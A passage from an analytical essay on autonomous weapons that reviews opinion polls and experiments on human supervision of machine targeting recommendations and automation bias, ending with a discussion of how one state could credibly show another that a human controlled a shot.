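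Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, tested how firm this opposition was. Without any context, 48 per cent of American respondents opposed the weapons and 38 per cent supported them. He gave other respondents different descriptions of the weapons. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, support was 61 per cent when the weapons protected US soldiers and worked better than the alternatives, and 41 per cent when they were offensive and no more effective. Because the descriptions differ in both purpose and effectiveness, the 20-point gap does not show how much each contributed, but it does suggest that the views of a sizeable minority depend on the description. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violate the public conscience.

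Carpenter disagreed with Horowitz in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016). She objected that he had presented possible advantages as facts without doing the same for possible dangers, such as civilian deaths or malfunctions. More fundamentally, she argued that a conscience holds people back when their interests pull the other way, but Horowitz had measured when people will set their moral concerns aside.

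Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He had tested favourable descriptions because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed autonomous weapons when given no such description. He also doubted that a question without context reveals a purer opinion. Someone who dislikes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones too, and many people know so little about the subject that they may have no settled view.

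Horowitz is right that one percentage from one poll is weak evidence of what conscience dictates. But people who change their opinion after hearing only good news about a weapon might change it just as much the other way if they heard only bad news, so his results do not show that the public has no serious objection. A lawyer relying on the clause would do better to look for objections that persist across many wordings and countries, and for the reasons people give. As Horowitz notes, public attitudes are still only one part of the public conscience.

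### What Americans say about human approval

The best-known international polls are now rather old. In December 2018, an Ipsos survey commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots found that 61 per cent of respondents in 26 countries opposed autonomous weapons and 22 per cent supported them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Poll Shows Strong Opposition to Killer Robots* (2019).

Most of the recent polls are American. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the think tank ITIF, reports a survey of 1,976 adults that Morning Consult ran for ITIF on 25 February. Morning Consult also surveyed 2,200 adults on 6–8 March for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose *National Tracking Poll* (2026) gives the results. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone survey of 1,397 adults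 on 19–23 March, after the US strikes on Iran had begun. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (September 2025) covers a poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit, that asked about rival countries.

| Question, in brief | Answers | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Should a human always make the final decision before any use of lethal force? | 79% yes | ITIF |
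| Should decisions about lethal force in war involve meaningful human judgement? | 75% agree, 11% disagree | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
| Should US policy require a human operator to approve lethal force before an AI-powered system can kill? | 73% yes, 13% no | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
| Should AI weapons ever have permission to decide on their own to take a life? | 29% agree, 57% disagree | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
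| What should the US do about AI-controlled weapons? | 49% research but not deploy, 21% develop and deploy, 13% not even research | ITIF |
| May the military use AI to select targets? | 36% support, 51% oppose | Quinnipiac University |
| Should the US develop autonomous weapons? | 39% support, 48% oppose | Gallup |
| And if other countries develop them first? | 53% support, 32% oppose | Gallup |

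About three-quarters of Americans want a person to make or approve decisions made with autonomous military systems, and ITIF found the same level of support among Democrats and Republicans. But the wording of the question about meaningful human judgement contributed to this support, because the only alternative it offered was to leave the decision entirely to AI, which few people would choose.

The 29 per cent who would let AI weapons decide alone are harder to explain. This group and the 75 per cent who want human judgement add up to 104 per cent, so at least 4 per cent of respondents gave both answers. Some may have taken the word "ever" to include special cases such as missile defence. Others may have been confused by a yes-or-no question with answers ranging from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

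The poll had no question about what counts as approval. The 73 per cent who want an operator to approve lethal force would probably object to A's boats treating silence as approval, but the poll does not establish this. It also does not show whether they would be satisfied with a supervisor who has 19 seconds for each recommendation.

Americans are also unsure whom to trust with these decisions. In an ITIF poll about decisions on AI, 22 per cent chose an independent scientific or ethics board, 14 per cent the military and 14 per cent AI companies, while 25 per cent did not know. This is modest evidence that using outside investigators would help a government convince the public of its account of a shooting. However, the question was about AI decisions in general, and even the leading choice, the board, was picked by fewer than a quarter of respondents.

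### Nine countries and six uses of military AI

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the broadest recent survey, conducted in January 2026, before the war with Iran. The survey covered 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses ranged from studying satellite images of supply routes to running a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

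The defence system scored lowest in every country, but only the British gave it an average below the middle of the scale, at 3.89. The three uses without lethal force scored higher everywhere than the three with it, although the gap was smaller in China and Taiwan. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in overall support, far less than differences between people in the same country.

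The researchers also found that the strongest predictor of support was a belief that AI benefits society, followed by hawkish views on military force. People who reject machine killing on principle were no less supportive of the six uses overall, but clearly less supportive of the defence system that acts alone. Campaigners therefore seem to be right that the public objects to autonomous killing in particular, but this objection does not seem to extend to software that recommends targets.

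The researchers' wording of the uses makes that conclusion less certain. They classify one use as having a human "in the loop", but respondents read only that AI systems suggest options for attack during combat. Only the defence system's description mentioned human intervention. That system was also the only one of the six that destroyed anything by itself, so its low score could reflect objections to the killing as well as to the absence of a human. But it was defensive, and people would probably have liked an offensive weapon less.

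Comparing these answers with the later American polls cannot measure the effect of the Iran war, because the questions and survey methods differed. In January, Americans on average rated the use of AI to identify potential targets for air strikes above the middle of the scale. In March, 51 per cent told Quinnipiac University that they opposed the military using AI to select targets. The war could have caused the difference, but so could the change in wording from "identify" to "select", or the switch from an online questionnaire to telephone interviews.

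### Fear of rivals

Gallup found that support for developing autonomous weapons rose by 14 points when respondents were asked to suppose that other nations had developed them first. *Adopting AI* (2023) cites a similar result from an earlier poll, in 2018, in which support for AI in warfare rose from 30 to 45 per cent if adversaries were developing similar weapons. Both questions included a reason to build the weapons but no reason against it, such as the danger of an arms race, so the results may exaggerate how far opinion would move in a real debate.

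*Beyond Killer Robots* contains a hint of the same reasoning. Jungherr and colleagues expected people who see AI as risky to oppose its military use, but these people were slightly more supportive of it. They may not want to face an enemy who has AI when their own side does not, though the researchers acknowledge that their data cannot confirm this.

If A's and B's citizens reason this way, each government can win support for its armed boats by pointing to the other's, even if neither public wants such weapons for their own sake. Support in A then depends heavily on what voters believe about B's boats, and they will mostly have to rely on their own government for that information. Reliable information about what each side had deployed would at least make the threat harder to exaggerate.

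### Mistakes count for more than a promise of accountability

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, ran an experiment that tested the main arguments against autonomous weapons one at a time. In June 2022 they asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-backed force about to strike a suspected insurgent camp in a Nigerian village. The commander could send a drone with a remote pilot who chose the target, or an autonomous drone whose software chose it. The researchers divided people at random into five groups and varied what they read about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents:

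- The first group read nothing specific about the risk.
- The second read that both drones carried an equal risk.
- The third read the same, and also that officers would be held accountable for any unlawful killing of civilians.
- The fourth read that the piloted drone was modestly more likely to hit the wrong people.
- The fifth read that it was much more likely to do so.

Only 7 per cent of the first group chose the autonomous drone. The odds of choosing it doubled when people learned that the risks were equal, which implies support of roughly 13 per cent. The odds were about ten times higher again when the piloted drone was modestly worse, which implies support of about 60 per cent. A still larger advantage in accuracy made no significant difference.

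Much of the initial opposition therefore rested on a belief about accuracy. In a separate survey, 300 people who read the scenario without any figures guessed, on average, that the autonomous drone had a 55 per cent risk of error and the piloted one 37 per cent. But accuracy cannot explain all of the opposition, because by the same arithmetic around 40 per cent of the fourth group still preferred the pilot, even though they knew this put more civilians in danger. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, likewise find that some people object out of moral conviction, while others mainly care about outcomes such as protecting civilians.

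The promise of accountability had no significant effect. This suggests that a defence ministry could not reassure the public simply by announcing that an officer will answer for mistakes. People may still care about accountability. They may not have believed the promise, and with fewer than 400 people in the two groups, the experiment could have missed a small effect. In another survey of 1,037 Americans, 57 per cent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but they were no less likely than other respondents to choose that drone.

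The philosophers' version of the argument from dignity had even less appeal. In the same survey, 71 per cent saw no difference in dignity between death from an autonomous drone and death from a piloted one, although 41 per cent considered the autonomous killing less ethical. Some explained their choices by saying that killing should be left to humans or that computers lack compassion, but they rarely put this in terms of dignity.

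These findings all came from Americans asked about insurgents, and either the respondents' nationality or the type of enemy might have skewed them. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Mind over Metal*, therefore ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, and varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk of error had similar effects in all four countries, the type of enemy made no significant difference, and overall support was highest in China. These results make it much less likely that sensitivity to error is peculiar to Americans.

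These experiments suggest that State A's citizens might accept boats that fire without approval if the navy could show that the boats made fewer mistakes than human crews. But participants were given the error rates as established facts from a neutral source, whereas A's citizens would get them from the navy, which has an interest in the result.

Research on drone strikes illustrates the danger. According to Duck of Minerva, Sarah Kreps found that many American polls on drones were worded as if the strikes were legal and effective, two of the main points in dispute. Support fell when the questions left out those assumptions, and fell further when respondents could consider civilian casualties. An honest pollster asking about A's boats would have to tell respondents who had measured the error rate and whether anyone outside the navy had checked it.

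### Nobody has separated openness from control

None of these polls or experiments separates a wish for transparency from a wish for human control. *Algorithmic Aversion?* comes close to isolating control, because people who thought both drones were equally accurate still tended to prefer the pilot. But they might have done so for several reasons, such as a pilot's ability to hold fire or to tell an inquiry afterwards what happened. The promise that officers would be accountable did not include a promise to publish the evidence.

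When Quinnipiac University asked about transparency, 76 per cent of people said that businesses were not doing enough to be open about their use of AI. The pollsters did not ask the same about the armed forces. They also asked who should read people's medical scans if an AI tool had been proven more accurate than humans. 81 per cent still wanted both the tool and a human to read theirs, and 3 per cent wanted the tool alone. This suggests that people want a human involved regardless of accuracy, but they may feel differently about their own scan than about a stranger whom a military system might target.

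A simple experiment could separate the two. Researchers would describe A's patrol boats to four randomly assigned groups. One group would read that a person approves every shot and that an independent body publishes an account of every shooting. A second would read only about the approval, a third only about the publication, and the fourth about neither. If publication raised support among people who hadn't read about human approval, that would show that the public values openness in its own right.

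These surveys also leave out perceived fairness. Respondents in *Algorithmic Aversion?* read about "equal risk", which meant that the two drones were equally likely to make a mistake, not that different communities faced equal danger. YouGov (2026) found that 32 per cent of 1,099 American adults trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make unbiased decisions, while 56 per cent trusted it little or not at all, but the question had no military context. *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (2022) reports an experiment on how people judge strikes when one state sets the limits alone or several set them together. This is relevant to shared operations, but people can regard a strike as legitimate and still think it spreads the risk unfairly.

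The closest measure is of blame. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three experiments that asked a representative sample of Americans about a drone's mistake that killed civilians, varying how autonomous the drone was. People blamed the operator less when the drone was more autonomous. This is somewhat reassuring for A's supervisor, since it suggests that the public considers how much a person could control. The experiments do not show whether people blamed the commander, the manufacturer or nobody instead, or whether they thought the blame was fair.

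To find out whether the public cares about equal protection, researchers could ask people to choose between two programs for a harbour district and a hill district. Both would wrongly flag the same number of civilians, but one would make most of its errors in the hill district. A second version of the question could have the fairer program make slightly more errors overall. The answers would show how many extra errors, if any, people would accept for a more equal distribution.

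### Imagined wars and missing publics

Respondents answered these questions in safety, about a weapon they had probably never seen. In ITIF's poll, 56 per cent had heard little or nothing about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, although it was in the news that week. Such answers could change quickly in either direction after a real incident. A shooting like the one in the disputed waters might turn A's public against the boats, while the loss of a crewed ship might make the same people demand more of them.

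Surveys from countries with direct experience of these weapons would help but are scarce. Jungherr and colleagues note that their nine-country survey leaves out Ukraine, Russia, Israel, India, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) surveyed people in India and Japan, as well as France and the United States, but mainly to study the stories they tell about such weapons. An abstract reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) describes experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a replica of a real targeting system, but civilians who live with the consequences may want something different from what soldiers want.

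Pollsters also usually ask people to imagine themselves as citizens of the state that uses the weapon. In 2015 the Open Roboethics Institute asked people to imagine being the target as well, according to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*. If their own country were at war, 71 per cent wanted it to use remotely operated weapons instead of autonomous ones, and 60 per cent would rather have remotely operated weapons used against them. The majority for human control was smaller when people imagined themselves as the target, perhaps because some doubted that an enemy's operator would show them mercy.

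## Experiments on people who supervise machines

Most Americans want a person to approve any use of lethal force, but approval protects civilians only if that person notices when the machine is wrong. Experimenters can measure how often people notice because they plant the errors themselves. Participants accept or reject a machine's recommendations, and the researchers compare their choices with the right answers. The correct acceptance rate is the share of good recommendations that people accept, and the correct rejection rate is the share of bad ones that they reject. A supervisor who approves everything has a perfect correct acceptance rate and a correct rejection rate of zero. The safety of the fishing crews near State A's patrol boats depends mainly on the correct rejection rate.

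Many of these experiments test whether people supervise machines better when their screens show them more information, as the diplomats who called for understandable interfaces hope.

### What to put on the screen

Much of this work uses a model that Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, developed for the US Army Research Laboratory. Psychologists use "situation awareness" to mean noticing what is around you, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model lists what people need to know about a machine to have that awareness when they work with one:

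1. What the machine is doing, including its current state, its goal and the action it proposes.
2. Why it proposes that action, including the constraints it took into account.
3. What it expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed, and how uncertain those predictions are.

At level 1, A's supervisor might see on the screen that boat 3 is about to fire on a contact. Level 2 would add that the contact is closing at 34 knots and matches the target profile in length and radar signature. Level 3 would add that the burst will probably disable the contact, but that the boat cannot detect what is behind it. In the disputed waters, that warning could have mattered more to the fishing crew than everything else on the screen.

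The levels do not have to appear together. Chen and colleagues suggest that someone short of time may need only the proposed action and the expected outcome. They also say that transparency should not always increase trust. If a display reveals that a machine is unreliable, users should trust the machine less. The aim is "calibrated" trust, meaning trust that matches the machine's reliability.

### Choosing plans for uncrewed vehicles

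*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known test of the model. Participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, an automated planner offered two plans and recommended one. Everyone completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of every eight missions, the recommended plan was wrong given outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent. Participants could catch the error by comparing the plan with the messages they had received.

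*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research organisation, gives the rates used to calculate the table below. The last column combines these rates, given that five of every eight plans were good.

| Display | Good plans accepted | Bad plans rejected | All decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | about 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | about 80% |
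| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | about 86% |

Accepting every plan would have been right 63 per cent of the time, and people who saw only the plan did little better. Adding reasons improved decisions on both good and bad plans. Adding information about uncertainty barely changed how many good plans people accepted, but it raised the rejection of bad ones by 14 points, probably because a statement such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" helps people see what to check. Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload or response time, although Chen and colleagues had expected extra information to increase workload.

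These results are encouraging, but even with the fullest display people accepted about one bad plan in five. The conditions were also favourable. The planner's supporting information was always accurate, even when its recommendation was wrong, and its recommendations were wrong so often that participants had good reason to keep checking.

Later experiments had less consistent results. Julia Wright and colleagues had participants guide a convoy while software suggested changes of route. According to Bhaskara, people accepted fewer bad suggestions when the software gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead. The improvement disappeared when the software also showed how old the fog report was, which seems to have created ambiguity that participants could not resolve. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people who saw predictions as well as reasons used more fuel than people who saw reasons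 alone.

Bhaskara concluded that some transparency helps and too much can hurt, but that nobody yet knew how much information to show or what kind. The findings on trust were also mixed. In Mercado's experiment, participants trusted the planner's choices more when the display included uncertainty, but *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two studies in which adding uncertainty did not raise trust further.

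### Why explanations can raise trust but miss errors

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a larger and more recent experiment. Each of 131 undergraduates, whose average age was 20, chose between two uncrewed vehicles for 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per mission. Software recommended a vehicle, and its advice was right 75 per cent of the time. For half of the missions, participants also saw graphs of how the software had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had taken into account. If the software had overlooked rain on the route, for example, the symbol for rain was missing from the graph, so an attentive participant could find the mistake.

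With the graphs, participants accepted more good advice, decided faster, felt less burdened and trusted the software more. But they did not reject more of the bad advice. They became more inclined to agree with the software in general, which helped because the software was usually right.

Some invented figures show why this matters for weapons. Suppose software makes 100 recommendations, 75 good and 25 bad. Without explanations, a supervisor accepts 60 of the good ones and rejects 15 of the bad ones, so 75 decisions are correct. With explanations, the supervisor accepts 66 good ones and still rejects 15 bad ones. Accuracy rises from 75 to 81 per cent, but the supervisor accepts ten bad recommendations in both cases. If these were recommendations to fire, A's navy would hit more of the vessels it meant to hit, but the fishing crews would be no safer. Someone reading a test report that gave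 only the overall accuracy could not tell that the number of bad recommendations accepted had stayed the same.

An explanation can raise trust for reasons unrelated to whether the advice is right. It looks like evidence of careful work. It also gives people a summary to read instead of the raw data, and they may stop looking at the map once they have a graph of it. And since most explanations come with good advice, agreeing is usually right. The study itself suggests that people do not always examine the extra information closely enough to check the advice.

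Supervisors also need to know something that contradicts an explanation before they can use it to spot a mistake. Mercado's participants had messages from their commander, and the students had the map. A supervisor told only that a contact is fast and matches the profile can't tell whether it is an attacker or a fishing boat running from a storm, because both could fit that description. To tell which it is, the supervisor needs evidence from outside the explanation, such as a camera feed or a radio call.

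The researchers also tested a simpler aid by showing half of the students whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in its advice. These students knew that the labels meant 90 and 60 per cent. When confidence was lower, they rejected more bad advice but also more good advice, so the labels brought no overall gain. An older experiment with pilots, by McGuirl and Sarter, found that confidence information did reduce automation bias. In that experiment, advice with a low-confidence label was right only 25 per cent of the time, so pilots could do well simply by refusing it, whereas a label that means advice is right 60 per cent of the time is much harder to use.

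### Random advice on whether to kill

Most Americans in the survey experiment on drone strikes preferred a human pilot unless the autonomous drone was more accurate. But people who say they would not hand such decisions to a machine may still defer to one when they make the decisions themselves.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, one with 135 people in a laboratory and one with 423 online. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to recall which symbol it had carried. After they answered, a robot gave its own answer, which contradicted theirs at random half of the time. They could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The instructions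 included a reminder that mistakes could kill children.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to fire or hold fire changed after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Whether the robot disagreed did not depend on whether the participant was right. Participants' first answers in the laboratory were correct 72 per cent of the time, so the robot was wrong in about 72 per cent of the cases where it contradicted them. Participants would have done much better if they had ignored it. The online group ended up doing worse than chance.

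The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants deferred about as often to a physical robot as to an image of one. Online, they changed 65 per cent of their answers in response to a plain machine that communicated through a text box, and 68 per cent in response to an animated humanoid that talked. People who rated the robot as more intelligent deferred more, and people who were less sure of their first answer were more likely to change it. Participants were somewhat less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which suggests they took the task seriously.

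Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and the participants did trust the robot more than its real ability warranted, but it is less clear that they were foolish to do so. On average they were only about 55 per cent confident in their first answers. The robot told them that it could make mistakes, but also that its makers had programmed it to process images. Nobody told them which answers had been right, so they could not discover that its advice was worthless. A sensible person with a hazy memory might well defer to the robot in that situation, and the blame would then belong mostly to whoever supplied it without testing it. This is a reason for A's navy to give supervisors regular feedback on how often the software has been right.

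The experiments also had no group that received random advice from a human. They therefore show that uncertain people defer to a machine, but not whether people defer to it more readily than they would to a colleague.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. Their results give some reason to doubt that thinking first would be enough, since participants had committed to an answer before the robot spoke.

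People have also deferred to machines in cruder tasks. *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which participants looked at scans of a group of people and had to pick out a terrorist. Essentially nobody who worked alone chose person C, but 35 per cent of those who were told that an AI had identified C did. One participant explained, "I think that advanced artificial intelligence cannot be wrong".

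People seem warier when the advice is openly moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in military dilemmas, participants who received a robot's advice often questioned its right to give any. One wrote that it "does not know moral correctness". None mentioned following it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons. These are participants' accounts of their thinking, which may not reflect what influenced them. Even if the accounts are accurate, they give limited reassurance about targeting software, which rarely presents its output as moral advice. It reports, for example, that a vessel matches a profile, and a supervisor who would never ask a computer whether killing is right may still rely on it to identify the enemy.

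### What experience with AI changes

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) compared advice from machines with advice from people. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds for each round. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it.

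They changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. Holbrook and colleagues reported much higher figures, but counted only the trials in which the robot disagreed. Across all trials, Holbrook's participants changed about 30 per cent of answers in the laboratory and 35 per cent online, which is much closer to 23 per cent.

People deferred to human advisers as well as to machines. Well-tested human analysts changed the most minds, but when advisers were still in testing, people preferred the algorithm. Describing an adviser as extensively tested raised the rate of switching by less than two percentage points overall, a surprisingly small effect. Telling naval supervisors that a system is new is therefore unlikely to make them much more careful.

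Horowitz and Kahn focused mainly on experience with AI, which they scored from each person's knowledge, familiarity and use. They expected deference to rise with a little experience and fall with a lot. In their model, people with the least experience switched to the algorithm's answer about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent for people with moderate experience and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

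Switching was sometimes the right choice, because half of the suggestions were right. A better sign that experience helps is that it seems to have improved people's decisions about when to switch. Among people who had done badly in practice, corrections made up about half of the changes that mattered for those who knew little about AI, and nearly 70 per cent for those who knew a lot.

The evidence is weakest at the upper end of the curve. Three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on a scale that ran to nearly 0.9, and only 25 of 9,016 people got both knowledge questions fully right. The researchers also did not assign anyone to gain experience, and people who have learned to program may differ from others in ways the survey did not capture. Still, if the curve does reflect cause and effect, a half-day introduction to AI could make A's supervisors more deferential than no training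 would.

Skill at the task also mattered. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25 per cent of the time when an algorithm advised them, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right. However, the average participant got only 2.65 practice rounds out of five, barely better than guessing, so most of this evidence concerns people who could hardly do the task without help.

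### Less time and more boats

A's supervisor has eight seconds to veto a shot, about as long as Horowitz and Kahn allowed and a third of the time the students had. In the nine-country experiment, people switched three to four points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds had both less time and better-hidden aircraft, so the result does not isolate the effect of time.

Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, studied time pressure, again with uncrewed vehicles. Extra transparency also improved accuracy here, but according to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the gain again came more from accepting good advice than from rejecting bad advice, and people became more inclined to agree. A supervisor whose whole job is to veto needs to get better at rejecting bad advice. Where silence counts as approval,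 as it does on A's boats, a supervisor who runs out of time approves by default.

Giving one person more vehicles to supervise also leaves less time for each decision. Bhaskara notes that armed forces want single operators to supervise several vehicles, and warns that this can make people lose track of the situation or rely too heavily on the automation. The size of the problem depends on how often decisions coincide. Suppose each of A's boats needs a decision once every ten minutes on average, at random times, and each decision takes eight seconds. About 3 per cent of decisions would overlap with another if there were two boats, and about 10 per cent if there were five. During an overlap, the supervisor would have to split the time between boats or leave one unwatched. Overlaps would be far more common in a real clash, because B's boats would probably arrive together.

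Confidence labels may be more useful in these conditions than they were to the students, who had only one task. Participants in earlier studies that found a benefit from graded alarms, which might read "potentially too high" before "too high", also had other work to do. Someone watching five boats could use a graded alarm to decide which boat to look at first, even if it did not help them judge whether to fire.

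### When the errors fall on one group

None of the experiments described here made the machine's errors more common for one group of people than for another, so they do not directly test whether supervisors correct or repeat a system's unintended bias. Their results do suggest what to look for.

A better display would protect people in both districts ashore. If A's reviewers improved as much as Mercado's participants did between the barest display and the fullest, they would catch about 129 more wrong flags in the hills and 26 more at the harbour. The risk in the hills would still be five times as high as at the harbour.

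Even this assumes that reviewers catch the same share of errors in both places, and they might well catch fewer in the hills. If the software flags a man because he travels at night and changes phones often, a reviewer who knows the area may recognise a migrant worker, while one who does not will find the software's explanation reasonable. A's reviewers may know as little about life in the hills as its engineers did. If so, the explanation would make the software's bias more persuasive to them.

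A could warn reviewers that the software is less reliable in the hills. The students' response to the "somewhat confident" label suggests that reviewers would then reject more flags, both correct and wrong. That would protect some civilians but miss some fighters. This tradeoff may be worthwhile, but the warning would not make reviewers any better at telling civilians from fighters. An experiment could measure this by giving reviewers the same number of wrong flags from a familiar group and an unfamiliar one, with and without the warning.

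### From students to serving crews

Trained crews would know their equipment and waters far better than an undergraduate knows a two-hour computer task. If competence at the task reduces deference, as the practice scores suggest, these experiments may exaggerate the problem. Experts have also taken part in more realistic studies of transparency, in settings including soldiers' manoeuvres, nuclear plant control and navigation at sea. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that these studies have generally found better performance.

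Other differences suggest the opposite. The machines in these experiments gave bad advice between a quarter and half of the time. A navy is unlikely to deploy software that poor, and a supervisor who sees one error in 1,000 recommendations has little reason to keep looking for errors. In an earlier experiment by Gegoff and colleagues with uncrewed vehicles, greater transparency helped people reject bad advice when the software was less reliable, but not when it was highly reliable. Improving the software may therefore reduce the number of errors but make each remaining one harder for a human to catch.

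Trained people can also show automation bias. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, examine incidents in aviation and in US Army and Navy air defence, and warn that the bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users to make obvious errors. Horowitz and Kahn point to two accidents involving the Patriot missile system that killed three people in 2003. The causes included faulty automation and an established practice of relying on the automated settings. No experiment with individual volunteers reproduces that kind of institutional habit, or a commander who has made clear he expects approvals.

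The machines have also changed since these studies, in which planners and robots followed scripts and their explanations were icons, graphs and stock sentences. A current AI model can write a new, fluent justification for each recommendation and answer a supervisor's questions about it. This could help a supervisor find a mistake, but such models also make things up. Horowitz and Kahn mention citations to articles that do not exist. Mercado's participants never had to deal with a false explanation, so we can infer little from their results about how supervisors would respond to one.

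Research on trust in autonomous weapons has relied heavily on argument. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) reviews 45 selected articles published between 2013 and 2023, more than half of which were position papers. The recent experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system come much closer to real operating conditions.

A's navy could also test its own crews by planting known errors among the recommendations in an exercise and counting how many the supervisors caught. The exercise would use the real displays, with the same five boats and eight-second limit. The crews would know that nobody could die, and they might be more alert than usual if they suspected a test. If they still missed a third of the errors, the navy would have good reason to doubt they would catch more at the end of a long patrol.

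## How one state could show another that a human was in control

A's navy can test its own supervisors by planting errors in an exercise. B can't run such tests, yet its commanders have to decide why A's boat fired in the disputed waters. If one of A's officers wanted the boat to fire, B may be under attack. If the software fired while the supervisor was looking at another boat, the shot was closer to an accident. A can probably find out which is true, but B has little reason to believe A's answer.

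### Why B may not believe a true answer

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational leaders ever fight. Because war is costly, there should be some settlement that both sides would prefer. He finds two convincing reasons why leaders may fail to reach one. They may be unable to commit to a bargain, or they may have private information about their strength and willingness to fight, and reasons to misrepresent it. This second problem is the main strategic reason for states to want openness from each other.

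In Fearon's simplest model, one state seizes part of what is in dispute, and the other either accepts the loss or fights. The first state does not know how much the other is willing to suffer to resist. Seizing more brings a larger gain if the other gives way, but it also raises the risk of war. Asking the other state for its limit does not help, because if a tough answer made the first state seize less, the other would give one whether or not it was true.

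On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. He meant it, but Germany's secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect in Berlin. States also hide their strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan could hardly have shown Russia its war plans to correct the Russian view.

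A's account of the shot has the same weakness as the Russian warning. If A calls it a malfunction, B's commanders will think that A would say the same after a deliberate attack, to avoid retaliation. If A says that an officer approved it, A may be trying to look resolute. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) adds that states usually settle such misunderstandings by discussing evidence, which is harder if A cannot explain why its software failed or promise that it will not fail again.

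In Fearon's account, a signal is informative only if a state with less resolve would not want to send it. Mobilising troops can meet that test, but it can also start a war. A needs evidence that it could not have produced if its story were false. Even perfect evidence would remove only one cause of war, since A and B might still doubt each other's future promises. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular war breaks out is partly a matter of chance.

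### Enough access to catch cheating, but not enough to plan an attack

A could let B's inspectors aboard. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states so seldom do this, given how much they could save by agreeing to arm less. In their model, one state might arm in secret while another monitors it. Leaving out their discount for the future, the first state will keep to a deal if:

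(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect a programme that has not yet succeeded. G is the gain from having the new weapon, k is the cost of the programme, and S is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, either because the weapon appears or because monitors catch the attempt. The right side is what the state expects to gain by cheating.

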